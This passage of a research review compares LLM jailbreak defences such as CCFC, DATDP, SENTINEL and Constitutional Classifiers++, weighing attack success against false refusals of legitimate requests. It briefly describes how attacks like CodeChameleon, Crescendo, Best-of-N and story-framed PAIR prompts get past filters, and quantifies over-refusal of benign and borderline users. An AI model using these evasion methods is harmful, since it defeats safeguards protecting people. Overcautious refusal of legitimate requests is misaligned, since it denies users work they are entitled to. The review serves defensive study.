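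With Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe wrongly refused 2.2% and 1.6% of prompts on those two sets. It reduced attack success from 29.3% to 10.0% on a collection drawn mainly from JailbreakBench (JBB), a public set of harmful requests and jailbreaks. On CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, attack success fell from 15.2% to 0.1%. Yin and colleagues also tested the comparison and the audit separately. The averages below weight each set of prompts equally.

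| Version | All attacks | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.7% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Comparison only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Audit only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The combined false refusal rate is 1.9%, within the possible range of 1.6% to 2.9%. Independent mistakes would have given almost 2.9%, so the two checks seem to block mostly the same harmless prompts. They also stop different attacks, since the comparison works best on CodeAttack and the audit on PAIR. This suits a rule that lets either check block a request. Without separate results for CCFC's tracks, it is unclear whether they also complement each other.

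Adding the comparison to the audit lowered the success rate of DAN, the older role-play prompt, from 32.6% to 24.9%. This drop is larger than expected, because the comparison alone stopped hardly any of these attacks. The likely explanation here is that, in the full system, the audit also receives the rewritten request and flags it if the rewriting has hidden or softened a harmful goal. Having both the original and the extracted version may therefore reveal harm that neither check finds alone.

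Yin and colleagues also let attackers revise their prompts against the complete defence. Of 100 harmful goals, LLM-Fuzzer, which varies existing jailbreaks, succeeded on 4, PAIR on 10 and a version of AutoDAN on 22. These are better tests than fixed prompts, and they show that a persistent attacker can still get past the defence.

One of the failures was a PAIR prompt that asked, as part of a story, for details about evading the law. The rewritten request was faithful to the original, so the comparison found no mismatch, and the audit did not rate the story as clearly harmful. DoubtProbe doesn't inspect the answer, so it could not stop the attack after those two checks.

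DoubtProbe increased total response time by only 5%, because the target model writes its answer while the checks run. That figure comes from ten prompts, each timed three times. The method still uses four extra calls, and it wastes the target model's work whenever it blocks a request.

### How much a harm check can do alone

CCFC's low attack success rates would be weaker evidence that its two tracks help if a classifier could stop most jailbreaks by reading ordinary answers. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, published at ACL in 2026, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters without any extraction. They used ten attacks, seven target models and 417 harmful requests. A filter could block either the prompt or the finished answer.

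CCFC's results for Vicuna-7B, one of the two models tested, depend heavily on the filter. The table compares Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and the reasoning model o3 as filters. The researchers simply asked o3 whether the text was harmful.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Success without a filter | Answers flagged by OpenAI's service | Answers flagged by Llama Guard | Answers flagged by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
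| AutoDAN | 88% | 50% | 83% | 94% |
| PAIR | 73% | 30% | 79% | 82% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 19% | 53% | 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 58% | 95% | 98% |

These are shares of all attack prompts, including those that failed, so a filter does not need to flag 100% of answers. The filters also flagged some answers that the study's judge had not counted as successful attacks. Even so, Llama Guard and o3 would evidently have stopped most of these attacks without a core question. When Llama Guard read both the prompt and the answer, at most 9% of each of the four attacks got past it.

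Hu and colleagues do not name CCFC's classifier. On DeepInception, a classifier as weak as OpenAI's service would leave the two tracks to stop most harmful answers, while one as strong as o3 could catch nearly all of them.

Reading the answer can reveal harm that is hard to see in the prompt. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and asks the model to decode it as part of a programming task. Against GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 39% of these prompts but 85% of the answers. The pattern reversed for Crescendo, which leads the model towards harm over several turns. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the prompts but only 11% of the answers, although the judge rated 43% of the attacks successful. CCFC checks only answers for harm, so it could miss attacks like these if the target model does not refuse.

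The filters also flag some harmless text. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests and o3 flagged 14%. One wrongly flagged request was for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed over recent decades. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per example and o3 took 7.22 seconds, so the stronger check would also add noticeably to the user's wait.

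In Yin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 led to refusals of 80.9% of harmless prompts on average. Xin and colleagues appear to have used the same version and found a rate of 6%, on harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. A difference in setup seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a difference in the prompts, which makes Yin and colleagues' comparison with Llama Guard unreliable.

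Applying the same classifier to the target model's ordinary answer would most clearly show how much the harm check contributes to CCFC. The closest comparison in Hu and colleagues' tests is Self-Examination, in which the target model judges its own answer. With this defence, DeepInception still succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time. But o3 flagged 96% of Vicuna's answers to DeepInception prompts, so the poor result may be due more to Vicuna's weakness as a judge than to the limits of checking answers.

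## How well the two-track design did in tests

Hu and colleagues tested CCFC on two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. They used fixed prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception, along with plain harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. On Vicuna, CCFC let through fewer attacks in total than any defence they compared it with.

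| Attack success on Vicuna | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| ICD | 70% | 80% | 54% | 100% |
| Retokenisation | 42% | 76% | 76% | 100% |
| Self-Reminder | 42% | 70% | 48% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 20% | 70% | 26% | 100% |
| Self-Examination | 12% | 4% | 12% | 88% |
| DATDP | 12% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| CCFC | 6% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

ICD (In-Context Defense) places an example of a refusal before the user's prompt to the target model. DATDP, the closest rival, uses another model to check several times whether the prompt is dangerous.

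The CCFC paper's abstract claims a 50–75% reduction in attack success rate compared with the best existing defences. This matches the improvement over DATDP on GCG (from 12% to 6%) and DeepInception (from 8% to 2%). The paper's discussion gives different Vicuna figures from its table. The table is probably right, since it agrees with the abstract.

Llama 2 is a weaker test because, even without a defence, the four attacks succeeded only 32%, 2%, 18% and 10% of the time. Hu and colleagues report near-zero rates with CCFC, but ICD, which hardly helped Vicuna, also stopped every attack on Llama 2.

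Counting refusal phrases probably doesn't make CCFC's own scores look better than they are. CCFC already screens out refusals, so this method will count nearly all the answers CCFC releases as successful attacks, including harmless ones. But it also exaggerates how often DeepInception succeeds without a defence, as Kim and Harris found with their model judge, so CCFC's real improvement against DeepInception is smaller than the table suggests.

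### Prompts and figures from an earlier paper

Hu and colleagues took their attack prompts from *SafeDecoding Attackers*, a public dataset of fewer than 1,000 rows. Xu, Jiang and colleagues had used these prompts to test their own defence in *SafeDecoding* (2024). They chose 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and generated GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts from them for each model, and they used a ready-made story template for DeepInception. Every rate in the table above is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 prompts per attack.

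Hu and colleagues seem to have copied the results for the older defences from the same paper. For all four attacks, the rates without a defence and with the older defences are identical in the two papers, although rerunning the defences can give different results. When Kim and Harris reran several of them, GCG succeeded against Self-Reminder on Vicuna 48% of the time instead of 42%, and DeepInception's success rate against ICD was 40% instead of 100%. Copying the results is reasonable if the models and prompts are the same, but it means the table isn't independent evidence about the older defences.

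Hu and colleagues may have miscopied some scores from Xu and colleagues' earlier paper. Their Vicuna baselines for plain AdvBench requests look like the earlier paper's column shifted by one row, which would give some defences another defence's score. All five of their Vicuna scores for how engaging the answers were also match the earlier paper's to three decimal places, although Hu and colleagues used 500 instructions and Xu and colleagues used 800. Xu and colleagues report the last of these scores, 4.452, for SafeDecoding, while Hu and colleagues report it for CCFC, so it is probably not a measurement of CCFC.

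SafeDecoding itself is missing from CCFC's comparison. It trains a second copy of the target model, called the expert, on refusals of harmful requests. It then chooses the first two tokens of each answer from among the likely tokens of both models, using adjusted probabilities:

adjusted probability = p + α (p_expert − p)

Here p is the target model's probability for a token, p_expert is the expert's, and α is 3. SafeDecoding then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The adjustment makes an opening such as "I cannot" more likely when the expert would refuse. On a harmless request, the two models' probabilities are mostly similar, so the adjustment has little effect. After two tokens, the target model continues as usual.

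The same Vicuna attacks succeeded against SafeDecoding 4%, 0%, 4% and 0% of the time, about as often as against CCFC. Hu and colleagues may have left SafeDecoding out because it needs some training and access to the model's probabilities, whereas CCFC uses only prompts and answers. Still, CCFC did not clearly improve on the best earlier results for these prompts.

### What 50 prompts can show

With 50 prompts per attack, CCFC's rates correspond to three, zero, one and one successful attacks, and DATDP's to six, one, one and four. The 95% confidence intervals below show how far the true rates might be from these results. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact but tends to give slightly wide ranges.

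| Successful attacks out of 50 | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.05–10.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.3–16.5% |
| 4 | 8% | 2.2–19.2% |
| 6 | 12% | 4.5–24.3% |

AutoDAN's score of zero in 50 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of several per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 50 attacks fail is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 2.5% when p is 7.1%.

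The intervals for CCFC and DATDP overlap on every attack. Adding the four attacks together gives 5 successes out of 200 against CCFC and 12 out of 200 against DATDP. If both defences faced the same prompts, as seems likely, only the prompts on which they gave different results help to show which is better. The published totals don't reveal how many such prompts there were, but they set limits:

- If every attack that beat CCFC also beat DATDP, seven attacks beat only DATDP and none beat only CCFC. Two equally good defences would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time.
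- If no attack beat both, the split is 12 to 5, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

CCFC is therefore probably the better of the two on these prompts, but the evidence is not strong. The calculation also treats the 200 prompts as independent, although the attacks reuse the same harmful requests, and it does not account for variation in the attacks themselves. The DeepInception prompts all use the same story template, so a score of 2% is weak evidence about other stories.

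### How DATDP works

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, have a separate evaluation model read the full prompt before the target model sees it. The evaluation model reasons step by step about whether the prompt could be dangerous to answer or could be an attempt at a jailbreak, then ends with "yes" or "no". It repeats this 25 times if it is the small Llama 3 8B, whose verdicts vary, or five times if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each "yes" adds 2 to a score and each "no" subtracts 1. With y "yes" votes out of N,

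score = 2y − (N − y) = 3y − N

DATDP blocks the prompt if the score is positive, which happens when more than a third of the votes are "yes" (at least nine out of 25, or two out of five).

Armstrong and colleagues designed this test for Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters and capitals, until one version works. Both evaluation models blocked all 1,045 successful prompts published with the original attack, and at least 99.5% of the prompts in three other sets of scrambled requests. Llama 3 missed two of 159 unscrambled harmful requests, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that scrambling makes a prompt look more suspicious. DeepInception's stories use ordinary prose, which may explain why 8% of them got past DATDP in Hu and colleagues' test.

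CCFC extracts a core question and also checks the finished answers for harm. DATDP as designed does neither and checks only the prompt, so comparing the two defences does not measure the effect of extraction alone. If CCFC's harm check would have caught seven of the 12 attacks that got past DATDP, adding that check to DATDP would have made the two defences equal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which Llama 3 judged the answers to 1,000 successful jailbreaks instead of the prompts. It blocked only 760 of the answers, but it blocked the answers to all three prompts that one of the prompt evaluators had missed, so the two checks complemented each other.

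### CCFC and Context Filtering

Kim and Harris appear to have tested Context Filtering, which gives the target model only the extracted request, on the same attack prompts as Hu and colleagues. The two papers report identical attack success rates for undefended Llama 2 on all four attacks, and their rates for undefended Vicuna differ only on GCG, by a single prompt. Their results can therefore be compared more closely than usual.

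| Defence on Vicuna | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context Filtering | 10% | 4% | 24% | 14% | 13% |
| CCFC | 6% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Intention Analysis (Kim and Harris) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.5% |

Context Filtering let through 26 attacks and CCFC let through five, a difference too large to be chance. Some of the 26 were harmless answers, since Kim and Harris's model judge counted only 19 successes on the same four attacks. On Llama 2, Context Filtering let through six of the 200 attacks, five of them from PAIR.

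CCFC's advantage could come from the core-full-core track, from its harm check, which Context Filtering lacks, or from its different extractor. CCFC also has no published result for ReNeLLM, the attack that did best against Context Filtering on Vicuna.

### The quality of ordinary answers

Hu and colleagues report these average scores, out of 5, for ordinary instructions:

| Average Just-Eval score | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
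|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.339 | 4.432 |
| Self-Examination | 4.309 | 2.172 |
| Paraphrase | 4.193 | 4.295 |
| ICD | 4.373 | 3.996 |
| CCFC | 4.353 | 4.398 |

CCFC's small gain on Vicuna is probably meaningless, because the two papers' scores for undefended Llama 2, 4.445 and 4.432, differ by almost as much. The gain is still small without the doubtful engagement scores, with Vicuna averaging 4.315 undefended and 4.328 with CCFC.

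The Llama 2 results are more informative. Self-Examination sharply lowered the quality score. Xu and colleagues saw the same drop and suggested that the model often labels harmless answers as harmful. A harm check that oversensitive would have sharply lowered CCFC's score too.

The helpfulness scores give a rough idea of how many ordinary requests CCFC refused. On Llama 2, helpfulness fell from 4.153 to 4.132. If a stock refusal scores 1 and the other answers kept their quality, this drop corresponds to refusing about 0.7% of requests, or three or four out of 500. CCFC could have refused more if its other answers improved.

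Hu and colleagues did not include DATDP in their quality comparison, so their results don't show which of the two defences disrupts ordinary users less. In Armstrong and colleagues' own test on 250 normal prompts, DATDP blocked none with Claude and one with Llama 3 (a question about meeting "hot girls in my area"). The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the share of normal prompts blocked were 1.46% with Claude and 2.21% with Llama 3.

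### Missing tests

Without separate tests of CCFC's parts, it's unclear how much of its protection comes from each track and how much from the harm check. Hu and colleagues say the double check usually makes up for failed extraction. If so, the harm check may provide much of the protection against the hardest attacks. They also suggest adding more tracks, each aimed at a particular kind of attack, though each new track could add false refusals.

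Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding's expert model both alone and combined with the original model. Alone, it stopped most attacks on Vicuna, with attack success rates of 8%, 8%, 18% and 0%, but its average Just-Eval score was only 3.203. Combining the two models raised the score to 4.296 and made the defence slightly safer. The combination was therefore valuable mainly because it kept the model useful, which the combined defence's attack success rates alone would not have shown.

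The CCFC tests included no adaptive attack either. The GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts all predate CCFC, so none was designed to mislead the extractor or account for the repeated core question. SENTINEL's developers did attack their own extraction method. Results for Intention Analysis suggest that adaptive testing can matter a lot. That defence let through only 2% of fixed PAIR prompts on Vicuna, but far more when Yeo and colleagues let PAIR make repeated attempts on newer models. The change of models may explain part of the gap, but CCFC's score of 2% on PAIR could also rise under an adaptive attack.

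The CCFC paper reports no response times and no tests on borderline prompts. *GraphShield* (Dong et al., 2026), a later paper on similar models, reports false refusals directly. It gives attack success rates of 1.9% on Llama 2 and 7.8% on Vicuna, with 7.1% and 6.8% of benign prompts refused. No other group seems to have published a replication of CCFC.

Defences meant for large services have had much more demanding tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system refused 0.036% of production traffic. At that rate, a test with 500 instructions would most likely produce no refusals. Attackers sent the system more than 560,000 queries, but no attacker found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended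 model would.

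## Measuring what safety costs in usefulness

CCFC barely changed the average quality of answers to ordinary instructions, but such an average can miss many of the ways a defence makes a model less useful to legitimate users. The defence may refuse their requests, give them worse answers, drop information they supplied, or make each answer slower and more expensive. Different tests detect these problems.

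| Cost | Tests that detect it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | Refusal counts on borderline prompts | Refusal counts on ordinary prompts |
| Answers made worse | Graded answers, win rates, exam scores | Refusal counts |
| Context lost | Tasks that depend on a supplied document or explanation | Short questions that need no context |
| Time and money | Seconds and computation per legitimate request | Averages that include refused attacks |

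The last row matters because refusals are short, so they can lower the overall average time even when legitimate users wait longer. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed a range of defences on 50 harmful and 50 benign queries, using a model that accepts images as well as text. Extra safety training plus a safety reminder cut the average time for harmful queries from 3.51 to 1.89 seconds, but raised it for benign ones from 3.56 to 4.34 seconds, an increase of 22%. The average over all 100 queries still fell.

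SENTINEL, which checks an answer up to ten times as the model writes it, has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues estimate that it adds less than 10% to generation time, and less in practice because it often stops after a few tokens, but that saving applies only to refused requests. On prompts of about 1,500 tokens, one check took 0.43 seconds on average, so ten checks would add about four seconds to a legitimate answer.

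### Refusing more, or telling harm apart better

A defence can stop attacks by making a model more reluctant to answer anything, which Long and colleagues call a safety shift. It can also help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which they call harmfulness discrimination. To separate the two effects, they asked a model whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and recorded the probability *p* that it gave to refusing. They then calculated

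mean shift = average *p* with the defence − average *p* without it

distance change = D with the defence − D without it

They calculated the mean shift separately for harmful and benign requests. D measures how far apart the two groups' values of *p* are. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

Suppose a defence raises the average *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 on harmful requests and from 0.1 to 0.4 on benign ones. Both averages have risen by 0.3, so the model has become more cautious without clearly getting better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. If the benign average had stayed at 0.1, the same rise on harmful requests would mean the model had improved at telling them apart.

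Safety reminders and extra safety training mostly made the model refuse more queries, harmful and harmless alike. Rewriting the query, for example by adding a statement of the user's intention, mostly improved the model's ability to tell harmful queries from harmless ones. Adding random noise had little effect. Long and colleagues found the same pattern in a text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B. The query-rewriting result is encouraging for defences that run a core question alongside the full prompt, since extracting the core question is much like stating the user's intention.

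The gains were smaller when the models had to answer. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of requests with images. MM-SafetyBench hides harmful words in the images, and the benign requests in MOSSBench look alarming.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: benign answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: benign answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
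| Stated intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Both | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

Stating the intention did not make the model refuse more benign requests, but it stopped few harmful ones. Adding a reminder stopped many more. The combination appeared to reduce usefulness very little on MM-SafetyBench, but on MOSSBench the share of benign requests the model answered fell by 11 percentage points.

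The probabilities also predict the models' behaviour imperfectly. The models refused more readily when asked to classify a request than when asked to answer it, and the two ways of ranking defences agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.59).

### What happens when the context is removed

Long and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles CCFC's core track. The model first described the image in light of the user's request, then answered using that description. Both versions of the experiment included the safety reminder, but the model still had access to the image when answering in only one of them.

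Removing the image from MM-SafetyBench prompts raised the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused from 34% to 96%, but it cut the share of benign requests the model answered from 96% to 25%. The 13B version's benign answers fell less, from 96% to 80%.

Part of the drop may come from the reminder's wording, which told the model to examine the image carefully and reply "I am sorry" if it found anything harmful. With no image to examine, the model may have defaulted to that phrase. Even so, a similar drop could occur with defences such as RID, which also combines an extracted request with a safety reminder.

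The loss was much smaller on MM-Vet, a general test of skill with images, where removing the image lowered the 7B model's score from 28.9 to 24.4. The same system refused three-quarters of the benign requests in another set, which could not be inferred from its MM-Vet score alone.

A comparable test for text would use tasks like request (c), where the answer depends on a pasted report, and requests like the bank trainer's in (b), where the explanation changes what a good answer is. Just-Eval and AlpacaEval consist mostly of short instructions, so they can measure only a little of the lost usefulness.

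### How the choice of benign prompts changes the result

Chen and colleagues measured SENTINEL's false refusals on 2,000 ordinary queries, taken from AlpacaEval and two other sets, and on 2,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Model | Ordinary, no defence | Ordinary, SENTINEL | OR-Bench, no defence | OR-Bench, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.93% | 3.05% | 15.76% | 34.02% |
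| Llama 3 8B | 0.77% | 3.09% | 7.44% | 29.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53% | 1.59% | 1.73% | 24.66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.53% | 2.05% | 5.34% | 20.76% |

SENTINEL raised the false refusal rate on ordinary queries by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. This result largely follows from the threshold, which its designers set to let through nearly all of a collection of harmless prompts. That setting doesn't limit false refusals on prompts that look more dangerous than those in the collection, such as the ones in OR-Bench, where SENTINEL raised the rate by 15 to 23 points.

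Very different defences can also look alike when tested only on ordinary queries. Circuit Breaker is a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. With Mistral, Circuit Breaker refused 1.68% of ordinary queries and SENTINEL refused 1.59%, but on OR-Bench, Circuit Breaker refused 67.88% and SENTINEL 24.66%.

Scores on standard knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests also fell with SENTINEL. On Llama 3, each score dropped by about 3.5% of its original value. SENTINEL either leaves an answer unchanged or blocks it, so it probably blocked about 3.5% of the answers that would have been correct. The lower scores would then reflect false refusals rather than a loss of ability.

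The 20.76% refusal rate on OR-Bench is closer to the rate for people whose work regularly brings them near dangerous subjects, such as the bank's fraud trainer. It does not estimate the share of all Vicuna users who would meet a refusal, because OR-Bench is not a sample of what people ask.

### The conflict over Intention Analysis

Intention Analysis has the target model state the user's intention before it answers. Published results conflict on how this affects usefulness. Kim and Harris report AlpacaEval win rates of 1% on Llama 2 and 4% on ChatGPT, which would make the defended models almost useless. The SecurityLingua paper, by Li and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 refused nothing with the defence and was slightly more accurate on average than without it. GPT-4's score rose on three of the four tests, including school mathematics (from 50.5 to 54.2), and fell on GPQA, a set of hard science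 questions (from 46.0 to 44.5).

The target models are one possible reason. Llama 2 is unusually quick to refuse, and an instruction to think about safety, ethics and legality could easily make it refuse more. In the SAID tests too, Intention Analysis lowered answer quality far more on Llama 2 than on Vicuna. But Llama 2's score there, 2.41 out of 5, is much better than one would expect from a 1% win rate, and ChatGPT is not known for being as cautious as Llama 2.

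The tests also measure different things. Multiple-choice and mathematics questions have correct answers, so a model can get full marks however much preamble about the user's intention it writes first. AlpacaEval compares whole answers, so the preamble, or a short and guarded reply, can lose to a plain answer from an older model. Quality can also fall when refusals don't increase. In Long and colleagues' results, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 97% of the benign requests in MOSSBench with the intention stated, one point more than before, but its MM-Vet score fell from 33.6 to 30.6.

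A more mundane possibility is that the studies graded different parts of the output. In the two-step version, the model's first reply only states the intention. If a judge saw that reply instead of the second, or saw both together, the defence would lose nearly every comparison. This is a guess, but it would explain win rates close to zero on two very different models better than refusals do.

Running both tests on both models, grading only the final answer and counting refusals separately, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, the 1% and 4% figures are poor evidence that stating the intention ruins ordinary answers. The GPT-4 figures don't show that it is harmless either, because exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

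### Scores that combine safety and usefulness

Kim and Harris combine the two sides in a single number, the Safety and Helpfulness Product:

SHP = (1 − attack success rate) × win rate

A defence that refuses everything scores poorly on this measure, but very different defences can get the same score. One that stops every attack and has a 50% win rate scores 1 × 0.50 = 0.50. One that lets 15.3% of attacks through and has a 59% win rate scores 0.847 × 0.59, which is also about 0.50. The second might be the better choice for a service that helps people write product descriptions, but not for one that answers questions about pathogens.

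The win rate falls in the same way whether a defence refuses a few users or gives many of them slightly worse answers, and the product has the same ambiguity. Scores are also comparable only between defences on the same model, because a stronger target model wins more comparisons even without a defence.

Subtraction has similar problems. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the false refusal rate on two sets of borderline prompts from the share of attacks stopped. Its defence dampens some of a model's internal updates when the model's attention becomes more spread out than it was on the prompt. On Qwen3-14B, the defence raised the share of attacks stopped from 72.71% to 79.14%, and false refusals from 2.87% to 7.40%. The combined score rose slightly, from 69.84 to 71.74, which hides the fact that false refusals more than doubled.

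The subtraction did expose a worse failure. TERM normally builds up its warning signal over many tokens. When Dang and colleagues removed this step on Llama 3.1 8B, the defence still stopped 94% of attacks, three points fewer than the full version, but its false refusals rose from 1.43% to 83.40%. Judged on attack success alone, the broken version would have looked nearly as good. Publishing both rates beside any combined score avoids this problem and requires one extra column.

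### How many legitimate users are refused for each attack stopped

Neither kind of score takes account of how rare attacks are. Let *q* be the share of requests that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks that succeed without the defence but fail with it, and *f* the extra share of legitimate requests that the defence refuses. Then

legitimate requests refused per attack stopped = (1 − q) f ÷ (q s)

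SENTINEL's results on Vicuna give realistic values for *s* and *f*. It lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 54.4% to 4.4%, so *s* is 50%. It raised the false refusal rate on ordinary queries from 0.53% to 2.05%, so *f* is 1.52%. The shares of attacks below are assumptions, and each row describes a million requests.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Refused per attack stopped |
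|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 13,680 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 15,048 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 15,185 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 15,198 | 304 |

The benefit shrinks by a factor of a thousand from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the number of users refused hardly changes. A laboratory test with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts has a higher share of attacks than any row, and at that share almost any defence looks worthwhile.

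SENTINEL refuses more legitimate requests when some of them are borderline. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is an attack and 5% of the legitimate ones are like those in OR-Bench, where SENTINEL raised Vicuna's refusal rate by 15.42 percentage points. It would then refuse about 22,100 legitimate requests, or 44 for each attack stopped, and about a third of those refusals would be of borderline requests.

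Refusing thirty harmless questions to stop one attack may or may not be worthwhile. A user whose harmless question is refused can often rephrase it, whereas a stopped attack might have helped someone defraud hundreds of people. An attacker can rephrase too, though, and blocking a prompt doesn't always prevent a crime. The calculation leaves out these factors, but it does show that a false refusal rate of 1% or 2%, which sounds negligible in a paper, can be a defence's largest effect by number of prompts.

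### What combinations of defences cost

CCFC combines several safeguards, and their losses in usefulness might add up. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026), Luo and Han tested combinations more systematically than earlier work had. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences of three kinds: guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that screen the finished exchange. They allowed 5 to 80 attempts at each harmful goal, depending on the type of attack, and counted the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded. This is a stricter test of the defences than giving each attack one try.

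They recommend three combinations for different needs. Attack reductions are averages over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and win rates are averages over Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Both are relative changes.

| Priority | Combination | Attack success | Win rate | Added delay | Total size of guards (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two prompt guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | −97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 43.1 billion |
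| Usefulness | Two prompt guards, two output guards | −94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 35.1 billion |
| Low memory | Two prompt guards | −86.7% | −9.6% | about 0 | 7.1 billion |

In the combination for usefulness, the prompt guards alone lowered the win rate by 7.0% and the output guards alone by 7.4%, but together they lowered it by only 7.8%. The guards evidently flag many of the same harmless prompts, which is the favourable case in the error arithmetic for CCFC's two tracks. Returns from adding guards also diminish quickly, as going from two output guards to four raised the reduction in attack success only from 83.7% to 87.6%.

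Changing the prompt was much less effective than screening it. The four prompt-changing methods in the attack tests add reminders, example refusals or specially optimised text. On their own, they cut attack success by 2% to 18%. None of them extracts a core question, so the results do not show what CCFC's extractor would add to a good pair of guards.

Luo and Han then tried their recommendations on two newer models, with new harmful goals and 250 benign prompts from XSTest, a borderline set. Without a defence, the models refused none of the 250. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

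| Priority | Attack success | Win rate | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −100% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Usefulness | −92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Low memory | −90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The best combination depends on which of the two measures of usefulness is used. The low-memory combination has the worst win rate but by far the fewest borderline refusals, while the one recommended for usefulness has the most. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite conflict in much the same way.

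Luo and Han attribute the XSTest refusals to extreme cases, such as a request for a fictional character's credit card details. They cite the high win rates as evidence that such refusals do not make the system seem less useful. But the win rates come from AlpacaEval, whose prompts are mostly very different from those in XSTest, and a person with a borderline question would notice that the system was less useful.

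### Refusals and computing in a production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* measures lost usefulness on real traffic instead of a benchmark. Anthropic ran the final version of the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and recorded what it would have refused. The paper compares four versions, including the two-stage system with the 0.036% refusal rate mentioned earlier.

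| Version | Computing cost, relative to the previous system | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final version saves computation by reusing the target model's internal activity. A probe, little more than a weighted sum of that activity, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores for those exchanges only.

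The 3.5% is a share of the previous system's overhead, not of the total compute used to run Claude. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the previous system in the table had the same overhead, the final version would add roughly 0.8%, though those two earlier systems were not built identically.

The refusal rates also need careful comparison. The newer paper compares its rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% reported for the original, which came from 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai. But its own version of the previous system refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of that difference. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage one, but it cut computing eightfold and had fewer serious vulnerabilities.

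A rate of 0.050% means 500 refusals per million requests, some of them correct. SENTINEL's rate on ordinary queries would mean about 15,000 extra refusals. The comparison favours the production system, because its classifiers target only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas SENTINEL has to cover fraud, hacking and everything else in a general list of harms. In an offline comparison, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists are probably refused more often than the average rate suggests.

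A defence built on core questions could use the same two stages. If a screen that needs little compute sent only 5.5% of traffic to CCFC, CCFC's extra model calls would fall from as many as four per request to an average of about 0.22, plus the compute for the screen. A bad extraction could not prevent an answer to the other 94.5% of requests. Any attack the screen missed would reach the target model without CCFC's protection.
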